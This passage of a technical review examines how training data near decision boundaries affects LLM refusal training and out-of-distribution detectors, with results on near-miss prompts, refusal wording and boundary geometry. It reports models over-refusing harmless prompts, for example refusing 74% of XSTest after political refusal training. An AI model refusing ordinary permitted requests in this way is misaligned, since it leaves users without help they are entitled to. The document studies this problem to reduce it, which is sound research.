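In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) study a developer who wants a model to refuse only some requests on a topic. Their model should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. They describe this boundary as the deployer's choice, since other developers might allow political persuasion.

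Refusal training on political requests alone also made the model refuse many harmless prompts. In the version with the most complete training data, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8% after four epochs, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words or subjects, compared with 2% before training. Part of the apparent gain in safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

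A generator makes near-misses by turning each harmful request into a pair of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation. The instructions for the harmful request call for a clear case 40% of the time, a borderline case 40% of the time and a mixture the other 20%.

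The training uses self-distillation, which means that the model learns from its own responses:

1. Give the model a harmful request together with an instruction to refuse, and keep the response if a classifier called WildGuard recognises it as a refusal.
2. Give the model the harmless half of each pair without any extra instruction, and keep its answer.
3. Train the model to reproduce the refusals when the instruction is absent.
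4. On the harmless requests, penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour.

The penalty in step 4 compares the trained model's probabilities $p_\theta$ for each next token $t$ with those of the original model, $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_t p_0(t)\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_\theta(t)}$$

Suppose the original model has a 95% chance of beginning an answer and a 5% chance of beginning a refusal. If training shifts these to 40% and 60%, the penalty is about 0.70, and it falls to zero if the probabilities return to their original values. The penalty therefore encourages the model to respond to near-misses as it did before training. This works well for Qwen3-8B, which originally refused very little, but a model that already over-refused would keep its refusals unless the developer filtered them out.

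Step 1 also has a selection effect. A single attempt failed to produce a usable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful requests. A simple pipeline would drop these requests, which López-Ávila and colleagues suspect are among the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left 0.2% without a refusal.

### The trade-off and the choice of checkpoint

López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless requests from the pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. After four epochs, the refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on harmless requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% on harmful ones. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the change is worthwhile as long as answering a harmful request is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

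How much near-misses help depends on the checkpoint, the point in training at which the developer saves the model. In one series of runs, the refusal rate on harmless political requests rose during training to 49% without near-misses, but ended between 3% and 8% with them. The next table shows a second series, which includes a second model, at the last of 12 epochs. For each model, both rows use the same general examples and refusals.

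| Model | Near-misses | Harmless pairs refused (%) | Harmful pairs refused (%) | XSTest refused (%) | Unsafe on general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0 | 90.6 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 4.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82.0 | 85.3 | 18.0 | 45.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 28.7 | 81.0 | 19.2 | 44.0 |

Other measures changed in different directions as training continued, so no single stopping point was best for everything. In the first row's series, the XSTest refusal rate fell from 25.2% after four epochs to 13.2% after 12, so a developer who looked only at XSTest would train for longer. But López-Ávila and colleagues found that later checkpoints often gave more unsafe responses on the general tests.

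The researchers claim only that harmless pairs reduce needless refusals near the boundary they measured while keeping refusal high on the harmful side. The XSTest column supports this caution, since political near-misses did not reduce refusals of harmless prompts on other subjects. The evidence covers one topic and mainly one model. The test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, applied to an earlier collection of requests. The researchers had not finished checking the two collections for near-duplicates. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because two runs with different random seeds never differed by more than 6.5 points on the harmless side.

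### Choosing and weighting the harmful examples

The harmful examples near the boundary matter too. Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each harmful request and measured each request's difficulty as the share of responses that a majority of three safety classifiers judged harmful. They kept only requests that produced both safe and harmful responses. They compared training on the hardest half of these requests with training on a random half, alternating the requests with the same harmless prompts in both cases.

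Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest half of the harmful examples reduced successful attacks from 7.9% to 5.1%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks from 30.0% to 49.0%. In a smaller model, successful attacks fell by 3.4 percentage points and refusals of these harmless prompts rose by 13.8 points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do roughly the opposite in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, giving less weight to harmful examples that resemble over-refused prompts. They first trained simple classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions using a model's activations. When tested on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the classifiers labelled most of them harmful. The activations may still contain information that distinguishes these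 prompts from harmful ones, because the classifiers had seen no near-misses in training and may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects instead of harmful intentions.

Their safety training pushes the model's activations for harmful requests and answers away from their original values. To set the weights, they average the activations for 1,000 over-refused prompts and compute the cosine similarity $s_i$ between this average and each harmful example. In a batch of $n$ examples, the weight is

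$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-s_j/T}}$$

Two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69 at a temperature $T$ of 1, and almost equal weights of 0.45 and 0.55 at a temperature of 4. The table shows the effect of adding the weights without the method's other changes.

| Model | Weighting | WildGuardTest harmful answered (%) | HarmBench harmful answered (%) | OR-Bench harmless refused (%) | FalseReject harmless refused (%) |
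|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | No | 6.4 | 11.7 | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Yes | 12.9 | 9.6 | 54.6 | 31.4 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 4.2 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 9.6 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 22.3 |

Over-refusal fell substantially, but both models answered about twice as many harmful WildGuardTest requests. Both changes may come partly from weaker safety training overall. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for the loss, the weights in a batch add up to 1 and the weighted sum is then divided by $n$ again, so with their batch size of four, even equal weights would shrink this part of the loss to a quarter. The Mistral result fits that explanation because it used a temperature of 4, at which the weights are nearly equal. But for Llama, the same temperature lowered OR-Bench refusals only from 74.7% to 70.4%, so the smaller loss can't account for the whole effect there.

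### The wording of the refusals

The responses in the training data can also cause over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and changed only the responses. They divided each refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained models on 1,024 general Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests, with no near-misses. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

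| Response to harmful training requests | Harmless XSTest (%) | Harmless OKTest (%) | Harmful AdvBench (%) | Harmful MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 statements, then rationale | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
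| Rationale that names the requested action | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the statement raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71% with little loss of safety, and models trained with and without it were about equally safe on jailbreak prompts. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) had earlier compared refusals with and without rationales, but Kim and Kim found that a rationale after the standard statement didn't help.

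The polite phrase did almost as much damage as the refusal statement, although it doesn't refuse anything. A fixed opening seems harmful in itself, probably because the model can learn to produce it whenever it sees a particular word. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no statements were added. When they chose a different word, the model answered 88% or 90% of the "shoot" requests. The effect was less specific for "money", because the model also answered fewer harmless requests containing "money" when the statements were attached to any of the other words.

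The wording of the answers to harmless requests can matter as much. López-Ávila and colleagues trained with about 5,000 general requests and answers from an outside dataset, then replaced the answers with Qwen3-8B's own. With nearly the same requests, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while unsafe responses rose modestly. Comparing near-misses with general prompts can therefore mislead if their answers come from different sources.

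### Near-misses compared with varied harmless prompts

Comparing the original triggers with their rewritten versions comes close to testing the effect of similarity while holding the number of examples constant. Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model with either the original triggers or less similar versions as the harmless data. The model refused 21.1% of Koala prompts with the originals, 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3. The level 3 result is slightly worse than the 57.2% with 22,000 Alpaca examples, so the triggers lost their advantage once they no longer resembled the harmful requests. But the less similar versions also made the model safer, and it answered about 4% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 8.0%. They also lack variety because they all derive from the same harmful requests.

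*Safety for Whom?* allows a comparison between near-misses and a more varied set of about the same size. After 12 epochs of training with 5,000 general examples, Qwen3-8B still refused 53.0% of the harmless requests in the held-out political pairs. With both sets together, it refused about 5%, and about 5,000 near-misses alone did nearly as well. The general examples were at a disadvantage because their answers didn't come from the model itself. But when they were paired with the model's own answers, in a slightly different training set, Qwen3-8B still refused 31%.

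On XSTest, general examples with the model's own answers reduced refusals to 3%, while adding political near-misses to general examples with outside answers left the rate at 13.2%. XSTest prompts are also near-misses, but they resemble harmful requests on topics other than politics. Training a model to answer questions about refugee policy does little to stop it from refusing to explain how to kill a Python process.

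A developer who wants to prevent both kinds of mistake needs near-misses on many subjects. López-Ávila and colleagues built a set of 11,955 harmless prompts in 18 categories, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. Examples include "shoot" in competitive games and "liquidate assets" in business. Training on this set reduced XSTest refusals more than training on the 5,000 general examples with outside answers did, and led to fewer unsafe responses. Like DOS, the set combines closeness with variety. But it is more than twice as large as the general set, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of selection.

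Near-misses can also come from an existing pool of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that takes the difference between a model's typical activations for harmful and harmless prompts and uses this direction to find harmless prompts near the harmful ones. According to the paper, random sampling would miss these prompts. That is a good reason to search for them, but it doesn't show how much they improve training. The method also assumes that one direction describes the boundary well enough.

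Some evaluations of near-misses also break the rule against training on test examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds a training stage that teaches a model to distinguish 500 toxic prompts from 250 that only seem toxic. The 250 come from XSTest, and the paper lists the same set as one of its five tests of over-refusal. A good score on that test could come from memorizing the prompts, so the other four tests are better evidence.

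Gupta and colleagues already have most of what they would need to compare near-misses directly with plain harmless prompts. They alternated harmful requests with harmless prompts in the jailbreak style, and they had a separate set of plain harmless prompts with answers from the same model. Training on the same harmful requests with the plain prompts instead of the near-misses would show how much of the fall from 83.8% to 49.0% depends on the harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks, rather than on including any harmless examples at all.

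## What nearness to a decision boundary means in high dimensions

ATOM and POEM select outliers by a detector's score, while developers of refusal training write harmless requests that share wording or subject with harmful ones. Both describe their examples as near a decision boundary, but they mean different boundaries and measure nearness differently.

### Class boundaries, detector boundaries and the supposed true border

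The detector boundary, where the OOD score equals the rejection threshold, differs from a class boundary, where two known classes tie. Researchers often also assume that a true border separates ID from OOD data. Chen and colleagues, for example, present outlier mining as a way to estimate this border more tightly.

Suppose the detector rejects any picture whose top class gets less than 90% from the cat-and-dog classifier. A fox that the classifier scores as 55% dog lies near the class boundary, but the detector rejects it by a wide margin. A fox scored as 91% dog lies far from the class boundary and just inside the detector boundary, so the detector accepts it. A developer who looks for outliers near the class boundary will therefore mostly find ones that the detector already rejects. The GAN of Lee and colleagues had this problem because it learned to make pictures that left the classifier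 unsure.

The true border is harder to define. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as inputs where normal data have a low density, but density depends on how we record the data. Suppose the brightness $x$ of valid pictures is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the camera stores the square root, $y=\sqrt{x}$, the density becomes $2y$ and dark pictures look unusual. If it stores the square, $y=x^2$, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$ and bright pictures look unusual, although the pictures haven't changed.

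Comparing two densities avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies both by the same factor. Training on auxiliary outliers compares two densities in this way, but the developer chooses one of them.

### How the outliers determine the border

Let $D(x)$ be a detector's estimate of the probability that $x$ is an outlier. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\log D(x)\big]$$

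With $p_{\text{in}}$ as the density of ID data and $p_{\text{aux}}$ as the density of auxiliary outliers, a single point $x$ contributes $-p_{\text{in}}(x)\log(1-D)-\lambda\, p_{\text{aux}}(x)\log D$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the ideal detector:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\, p_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

If $\lambda = 1$, which gives the two kinds of data equal weight, $D^*$ exceeds 50% wherever the auxiliary outliers are denser than the ID data. The formula doesn't include the distribution of future OOD inputs, so even with unlimited data and a perfect network, the developer finds the border between the ID data and the selected outliers.

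The formula also holds for a reject class. Under the uniform target, the ideal classifier's highest class probability depends on both this border and the class boundaries. With two classes and $\lambda=1$, that probability is 75% for an unmistakable dog at a point where ID data and outliers are equally dense. It is only 50% for a picture that could equally well show a cat or a dog, even where ID data are nine times as dense as outliers. A score based on the highest class probability therefore ranks the ambiguous picture as more likely to be an outlier. A reject class reverses the order, with outlier probabilities of 50% for the unmistakable dog and 10% for the ambiguous picture.

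A one-dimensional example shows how far the border can move. Let the ID data follow a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and spread the outliers evenly between −10 and 10, so that they have a density of 0.05. The border lies where

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2} = 0.05$$

which gives $x = \pm 2.04$. The table compares this with two other sets of outliers, again at equal weight.

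| Outliers spread evenly over | Distance of the border from 0 | ID data rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 2.04 | 4.2 |
| −100 to 100 | 2.96 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 to 4 on both sides of 0 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

Adding remote outliers moves the border outwards because a smaller share of the outliers then falls close to the ID data, while selecting near ones moves it inwards. In the last row, the outliers are denser than the ID data throughout the outliers' range, so the border sits at the inner edge of that range. None of these outliers lies beyond 4, so the formula gives $D^*=0$ there. The ideal detector therefore accepts an input at 6, even though ID data almost never reach that value. A real network has to extrapolate and might reject the input, but its training loss does not favour rejecting it.

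Developers usually choose the threshold using ID data instead of setting it at 50%. If they set it to accept 95% of ID data, the inner border lies at about 1.96 for all three sets, so the shift from 2.04 to 1.5 disappears, but the gap beyond 4 remains. If the OOD inputs at test time are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the ideal detector trained on outliers from that whole range accepts about 20% of them, while the one trained on the near outliers accepts about 80%. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight, detection of noise became slightly worse, which is a much milder version of this effect.

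Selecting outliers near the detector's own border can also move that border, which changes the outliers selected next. Suppose a developer starts with outliers from −10 to 10, keeps only those within 1 unit of the border at 2.04, and trains a new ideal detector on them. The selected outliers have a density of 0.25, which is higher than that of the ID data throughout their range. At the 50% threshold, the border therefore moves to 1.04 and the detector rejects about 30% of ID data. This happens because the pool overlaps the ID data, a form of contamination. ATOM limits the effect by skipping the hardest outliers, and a real network changes only gradually from one epoch to the next. Even so, "near the boundary" refers to the detector at one point in its training.

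### Length and distance in 3,072 dimensions

Chen and colleagues illustrate mining with a two-dimensional drawing in which outliers surround a few clusters of ID points. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and several features of the drawing don't hold in that many dimensions.

Points from a standard normal distribution gather near the centre in one or two dimensions, but in high dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell far from it. The squared length of a point in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ squares that each average 1, so its length is close to $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, the length is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Practically no points lie near the centre, even though the density there is about $e^{1536}$ times the density in the shell. A detector that rejects only low-density inputs would therefore accept the centre, where ID inputs almost never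 occur. This may partly explain why PixelCNN++ gave house numbers a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 pictures it was trained on.

Small differences also add up across coordinates. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the ID data and 1.1 in the outliers. The best possible classifier is right about 52% of the time using one coordinate, but more than 99.9% of the time using all 3,072, because the outlier vectors have a length of about 61.0 and the ID vectors about 55.4. The outliers are therefore easy to detect even though they are near the ID data in every coordinate. Similarly, classifiers in the 2018 experiments could recognise slightly noisy pictures by their noise alone.

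Real pictures behave less regularly than random points. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, discuss a theorem about the ratio

$$\frac{\text{largest distance}-\text{smallest distance}}{\text{smallest distance}}$$

for pairs of points. Under certain conditions, it approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, so that all points become about equally far apart. For 50,000 random points in a cube with CIFAR's 3,072 dimensions, the ratio would be roughly 0.14. For the real CIFAR-10 training pictures, Burfitt and colleagues obtain about 10. They call this relatively small because the longest possible distance between two pictures is 55.4, but 10 is a ratio and not a distance. It means that the largest distance is 11 times the smallest. A single pair of near-duplicates could produce a ratio that high, so it says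 little about typical pairs. Still, it gives no sign that distances between pictures have become nearly equal, and "nearest" can keep some meaning for them.

### How many outliers it takes to cover every direction

A two-dimensional ring needs few outliers. Each one has a third of all directions within 60 degrees of it, so three evenly spaced outliers leave no direction further away than that. In ten dimensions, an outlier has about 6% of directions within 60 degrees, and 100 random outliers would miss only about 0.2% of directions. In 3,072 dimensions, the share is at most

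$$e^{-3072/8} = e^{-384} \approx 10^{-167}$$

so covering every direction would take at least $10^{167}$ outliers. Burfitt and colleagues make a similar point with grids. A grid with 100 positions along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $100^n$ in $n$ dimensions.

The theorem for ATOM has the same difficulty, because its informative outliers must surround the ID data. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the margin $\gamma$ grows as $d^{1/8}$, so the factor $\exp(C\gamma^4)$ in their general bound on the number of auxiliary outliers becomes

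$$\exp(C\sqrt{d})$$

With $C=1$, this is about $10^{24}$ for CIFAR images and about $10^{168}$ for 224×224 colour photographs. ATOM used a pool of 80 million images. The exponential probably reflects coverage, because a misplaced ball contains only the outliers that lie roughly in the direction of its error, and few outliers do.

The bound gives a sufficient number of outliers, so a smaller number might also work. It is also extremely sensitive to the constant. With $C=1/8$, the factor for CIFAR pictures would be only about 1,000. If the informative outliers are spread perfectly evenly and make up 1% of the pool, the theorem requires only about 4 million auxiliary outliers, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the pool could supply that many. But web pictures are not spread evenly around the ID data, and a developer can't check whether they are.

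Detectors trained on random web pictures nevertheless learned to reject icons, noise and house numbers, so training evidently doesn't require outliers in every direction of pixel space. One likely reason is that a classifier responds to far fewer directions than there are in its input space. Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, examined the 512 features that three CIFAR-10 networks compute before their last layer. By the end of training, the single direction in which the features of cats and dogs varied most was enough to separate all the training cats from all the training dogs.

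If outliers of many kinds differ from ID data in the same few features, training on some of them will help with the rest. But a detector that uses only these features will miss an OOD input that differs from the ID data only in directions the network doesn't use.

### Measured distances to class boundaries

Several researchers have measured where real networks place the boundaries between classes. They did not measure the threshold surface of an OOD detector, so their results are only indirectly relevant to selecting outlier data.

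*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes an apparent contradiction. The class boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions, and it takes noise of very large variance to change the classifier's answer. Yet for almost any image, a tiny change in some directions is enough to change it.

In high dimensions, even a flat decision boundary can be close to a picture in one direction and far from it in most others. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 units from the picture at its nearest point. A random line through the picture in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path, so the median distance to the boundary along such a line is about 8.2 units, or 82 times the shortest distance. Adding random noise to the picture will therefore seldom move it across the boundary.

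In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their networks classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures a network still classified correctly after a change of a given length, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The counts are the paper's accuracies divided by the accuracy on unchanged pictures.

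| Length of change | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

A change of length 0.25 alters each colour value by about 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After ordinary training, such a change was enough to alter the predicted class of 98 pictures in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. If the boundary were a single flat surface, every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to it and never reach it. The boundary must therefore bend around the picture, or several class boundaries must lie close by. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinary networks tend to curve around the picture.

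They also tested random mixtures of the directions they found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. They conclude that the boundary lies close to natural pictures within "large" subspaces, but 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 dimensions. They left out mixtures that reached a boundary only at impossible colour values, so the remaining distances may be shorter than the true average.

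The training method affected the distances and the curvature more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. It also affected which classes lay nearby. For eight of the ten classes, adversarial training made the mixture of neighbouring classes more even. The class nearest to a picture in pixel space therefore depends partly on the training method, and it may not be the class a person would judge most similar.

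Detectors seem to have the same weakness, since small perturbations get almost every OOD picture past a detector trained with Outlier Exposure. Nearly every picture is therefore near a boundary, so pixel distance is not useful for choosing "near" outliers.

Burfitt and colleagues measured the size of the class boundary instead of the distance to it. They draw random points in a region of the input space and count how many lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the boundary. If $A$ is the boundary's surface volume (its area, in three dimensions), a formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939 gives the volume of the layer around it as

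$$V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon A + \text{terms in } \epsilon^3 \text{ and higher powers}$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the share of points in the layer is therefore roughly proportional to $A$.

With 100,000 points, the standard error of such a share is at most 0.16 percentage points in any number of dimensions. But the same points have a 90% chance of missing a region that takes up a millionth of the volume. Similarly, a random sample of outliers can represent a pool well on average and still miss a rare kind of input that the detector wrongly accepts.

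Burfitt and colleagues trained image classifiers with different rates of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary midway between images of different classes generally grew as the dropout rate rose. Non-convolutional networks showed less consistent patterns. A smaller boundary near the data may therefore indicate a better classifier, but the result depends on where one measures the boundary.

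The choice of distance measure matters too. They use the largest change to any single colour value, because a fast attack is available for it, and they argue that ordinary (Euclidean) distance differs only by a constant factor. Their theorem puts this factor at about 0.8, which can't be right, because Euclidean distance is never shorter than the largest single change. The formula seems to be missing a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, and including it gives about 44 for a CIFAR image. Their comparisons between networks still hold, since the factor barely varies from one flat boundary to another, but a boundary that is 0.001 away by their measure can be 0.044 away in Euclidean distance.

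Yao seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Paiton and colleagues, that no training pictures are ambiguous in the sense of having equal class probabilities. After full training, a CIFAR-10 network gave almost every cat and dog picture in the training set a probability close to 1 for its correct class. But earlier in training, when the network already classified over 99% of the training pictures correctly, some cat and dog pictures still overlapped near the boundary.

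The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A network can give a picture a 99.9% probability of being a cat even though a tiny, carefully chosen change would switch the label to "dog". Yao's result also shows why it matters when pictures are selected, since a developer who looks for ambiguous training pictures will find some before training ends and almost none afterwards. However, Yao looked only at ID pictures, so outliers may remain ambiguous even for a finished network.

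### Distance to class boundaries in feature space

Distance to a decision boundary is more informative when measured in the network's feature space than in pixel space. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, found that ID inputs tend to lie further from the class boundaries there than OOD inputs do. Their detector, fDBD, uses this difference and needs no training on outliers.

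The last layer of a classifier is linear. It computes the logit of class $c$ from the features $z$ as $w_c^{\top}z+b_c$, so the tie between two classes is a flat surface. If the predicted class is $k$, the distance to its tie with class $c$ is

$$\tilde D(z,c) = \frac{\big|(w_k-w_c)^{\top}z+(b_k-b_c)\big|}{\lVert w_k-w_c\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two logits. With more than two classes, the formula can underestimate the distance to class $c$ because a third class may lie in between. It is still exact for the nearest boundary.

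Features far from the mean training feature $\mu$ tend to be far from the class boundaries, whether or not the input is familiar. Liu and Qin therefore average $\tilde D$ over all the other classes and divide by $\lVert z-\mu\rVert$. A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar input. Suppose a dog is 2 units from the cat–dog boundary and 4 from $\mu$, while a fox is 3 from the boundary and 12 from $\mu$. The fox is further from the boundary, but its ratio is lower than the dog's (0.25 versus 0.5), so the detector ranks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

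The table gives average AUROCs over four OOD test sets for each classifier.

| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC (%) | ImageNet-1K AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 90.14 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 91.83 | 86.17 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 94.15 | 85.01 |
| fDBD | 94.20 | 89.26 |

Without the division, the average distance to the class boundaries had an AUROC of about 86.5% on ImageNet-1K, as good as the energy score. Distance from $\mu$ had an AUROC of about 52%, close to guessing, so most of the information comes from the distances to the boundaries. Averaging over all the boundaries worked better than using only the nearest one, so the predicted class's lead over all the other classes matters more than its lead over the closest competitor.

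This is good evidence against dismissing class boundaries altogether, but it doesn't support choosing outliers near them. If OOD inputs usually lie close to class boundaries, outliers near the boundaries are typical, and the detector already ranks them correctly. The difficult outliers lie deep inside a class region, like a fox that the classifier confidently labels a dog.

Liu and Qin also offer a theorem that, among features at the same distance from $\mu$, ID features lie further from the nearest class boundary on average. They model each class as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and count the region within $2\sigma$ of a class average as ID. With 512 features, as in a standard ResNet-18, a typical point from such a Gaussian lies about $22.6\sigma$ from its class average, so this region would contain practically none of the ID data. The theorem makes sense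 only if the features vary in very few directions, so the case for fDBD depends on its measured results.

### Prompts, sampled answers and directions of refusal

Most measurements of boundary geometry come from image classifiers. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect many of the findings to carry over to language, but only if distance is meaningful in some representation of text, such as a language model's embeddings.

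Burfitt and colleagues define a boundary point as one with inputs of different classes arbitrarily close to it. By this definition, no prompt is on a boundary, because prompts are discrete and a small enough neighbourhood of a prompt contains only that prompt. Embedding space is continuous, but most points between the embeddings of two prompts don't correspond to any text.

The distance between two prompts can instead be measured by counting edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ from it by one token. Some mean almost the same thing, but others don't, as when a question about how to kill a process becomes one about how to kill a neighbour. A tiny change to an image normally shouldn't change its label, but changing one word in a request can make it right to refuse rather than answer.

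A language model may also refuse a prompt in one sample and answer it in the next, so a developer has to estimate the probability of refusal and choose a level, such as 50%, as the boundary. If a model refuses a prompt 40% of the time, a single sample puts the prompt on the wrong side of that boundary 40% of the time. A majority of ten samples does so about 17% of the time, and a majority of 64, the number Gupta and colleagues drew for each request, about 4%.

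The probability of refusal also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely words. If the first word decides between refusing and answering, a refusal rate of 40% at a temperature of 1 falls to about 31% at 0.5, and to zero if the model always picks the more likely word. For the same model, a prompt can therefore be near the boundary at one temperature and far from it at another.

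Measuring distances between activations avoids the problem of discrete text, but it requires choosing which directions to measure. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* uses a single direction to find near-misses, and that direction would be misleading if refusal depended on different directions for different tasks.

Suppose one activation tracks violence, another tracks political persuasion, and the model refuses when either exceeds 1. A prompt at (0.9, 0) is 0.1 below the violence threshold, while one at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.4 below both thresholds. A developer who averages the two activations gets 0.45 for the first prompt and 0.6 for the second, and wrongly concludes that the second is closer to refusal. The model also refuses a prompt at (1.1, −0.5), even though its average is 0.3.

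The refusal experiments by López-Ávila and colleagues are consistent with this, since their political near-misses reduced needless refusals about politics but not those in XSTest. They measured responses, not activations, so the separation could also have other causes. A developer could test for it by measuring a refusal direction for each subject and checking whether it predicts refusals on the others.

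### Three usable meanings of "near"

Nearness is easiest to apply as a ranking by score, because this requires no distance between inputs. ATOM's ranking stays the same if the developer replaces reject probabilities with their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, but a ranking by closeness to a threshold can change. With a threshold of 0.9, an outlier with a reject probability of 0.99 is closer than one with 0.70, since the gaps are 0.09 and 0.20. In log-odds the gaps are 2.40 and 1.35, so the second outlier is closer. A developer who selects outliers "near the threshold" should therefore state the scale as well as the detector and the epoch.

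Feature distance can distinguish inputs that have similar scores, and DOS uses it to find different kinds of outliers among them. But its scale is arbitrary. If a developer doubles every feature and halves the weights of the last layer, the network's outputs stay the same but every feature distance doubles. Liu and Qin's ratio cancels this factor, and DOS removes it by dividing each feature vector by its length. Without such a step, feature distances from two networks are not comparable.

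In a matched pair, the developer creates two inputs that differ in a chosen respect and call for different responses. Nearness comes from how the pair is made, so the developer doesn't need to measure distance. With pictures, a developer can also locate the class boundary between the two. Burfitt and colleagues repeatedly halve the line between two training pictures of different classes, and ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Two requests have no midpoint, but a developer can change one phrase at a time and record where the model begins to refuse. Each pair tests only the difference the developer chose.
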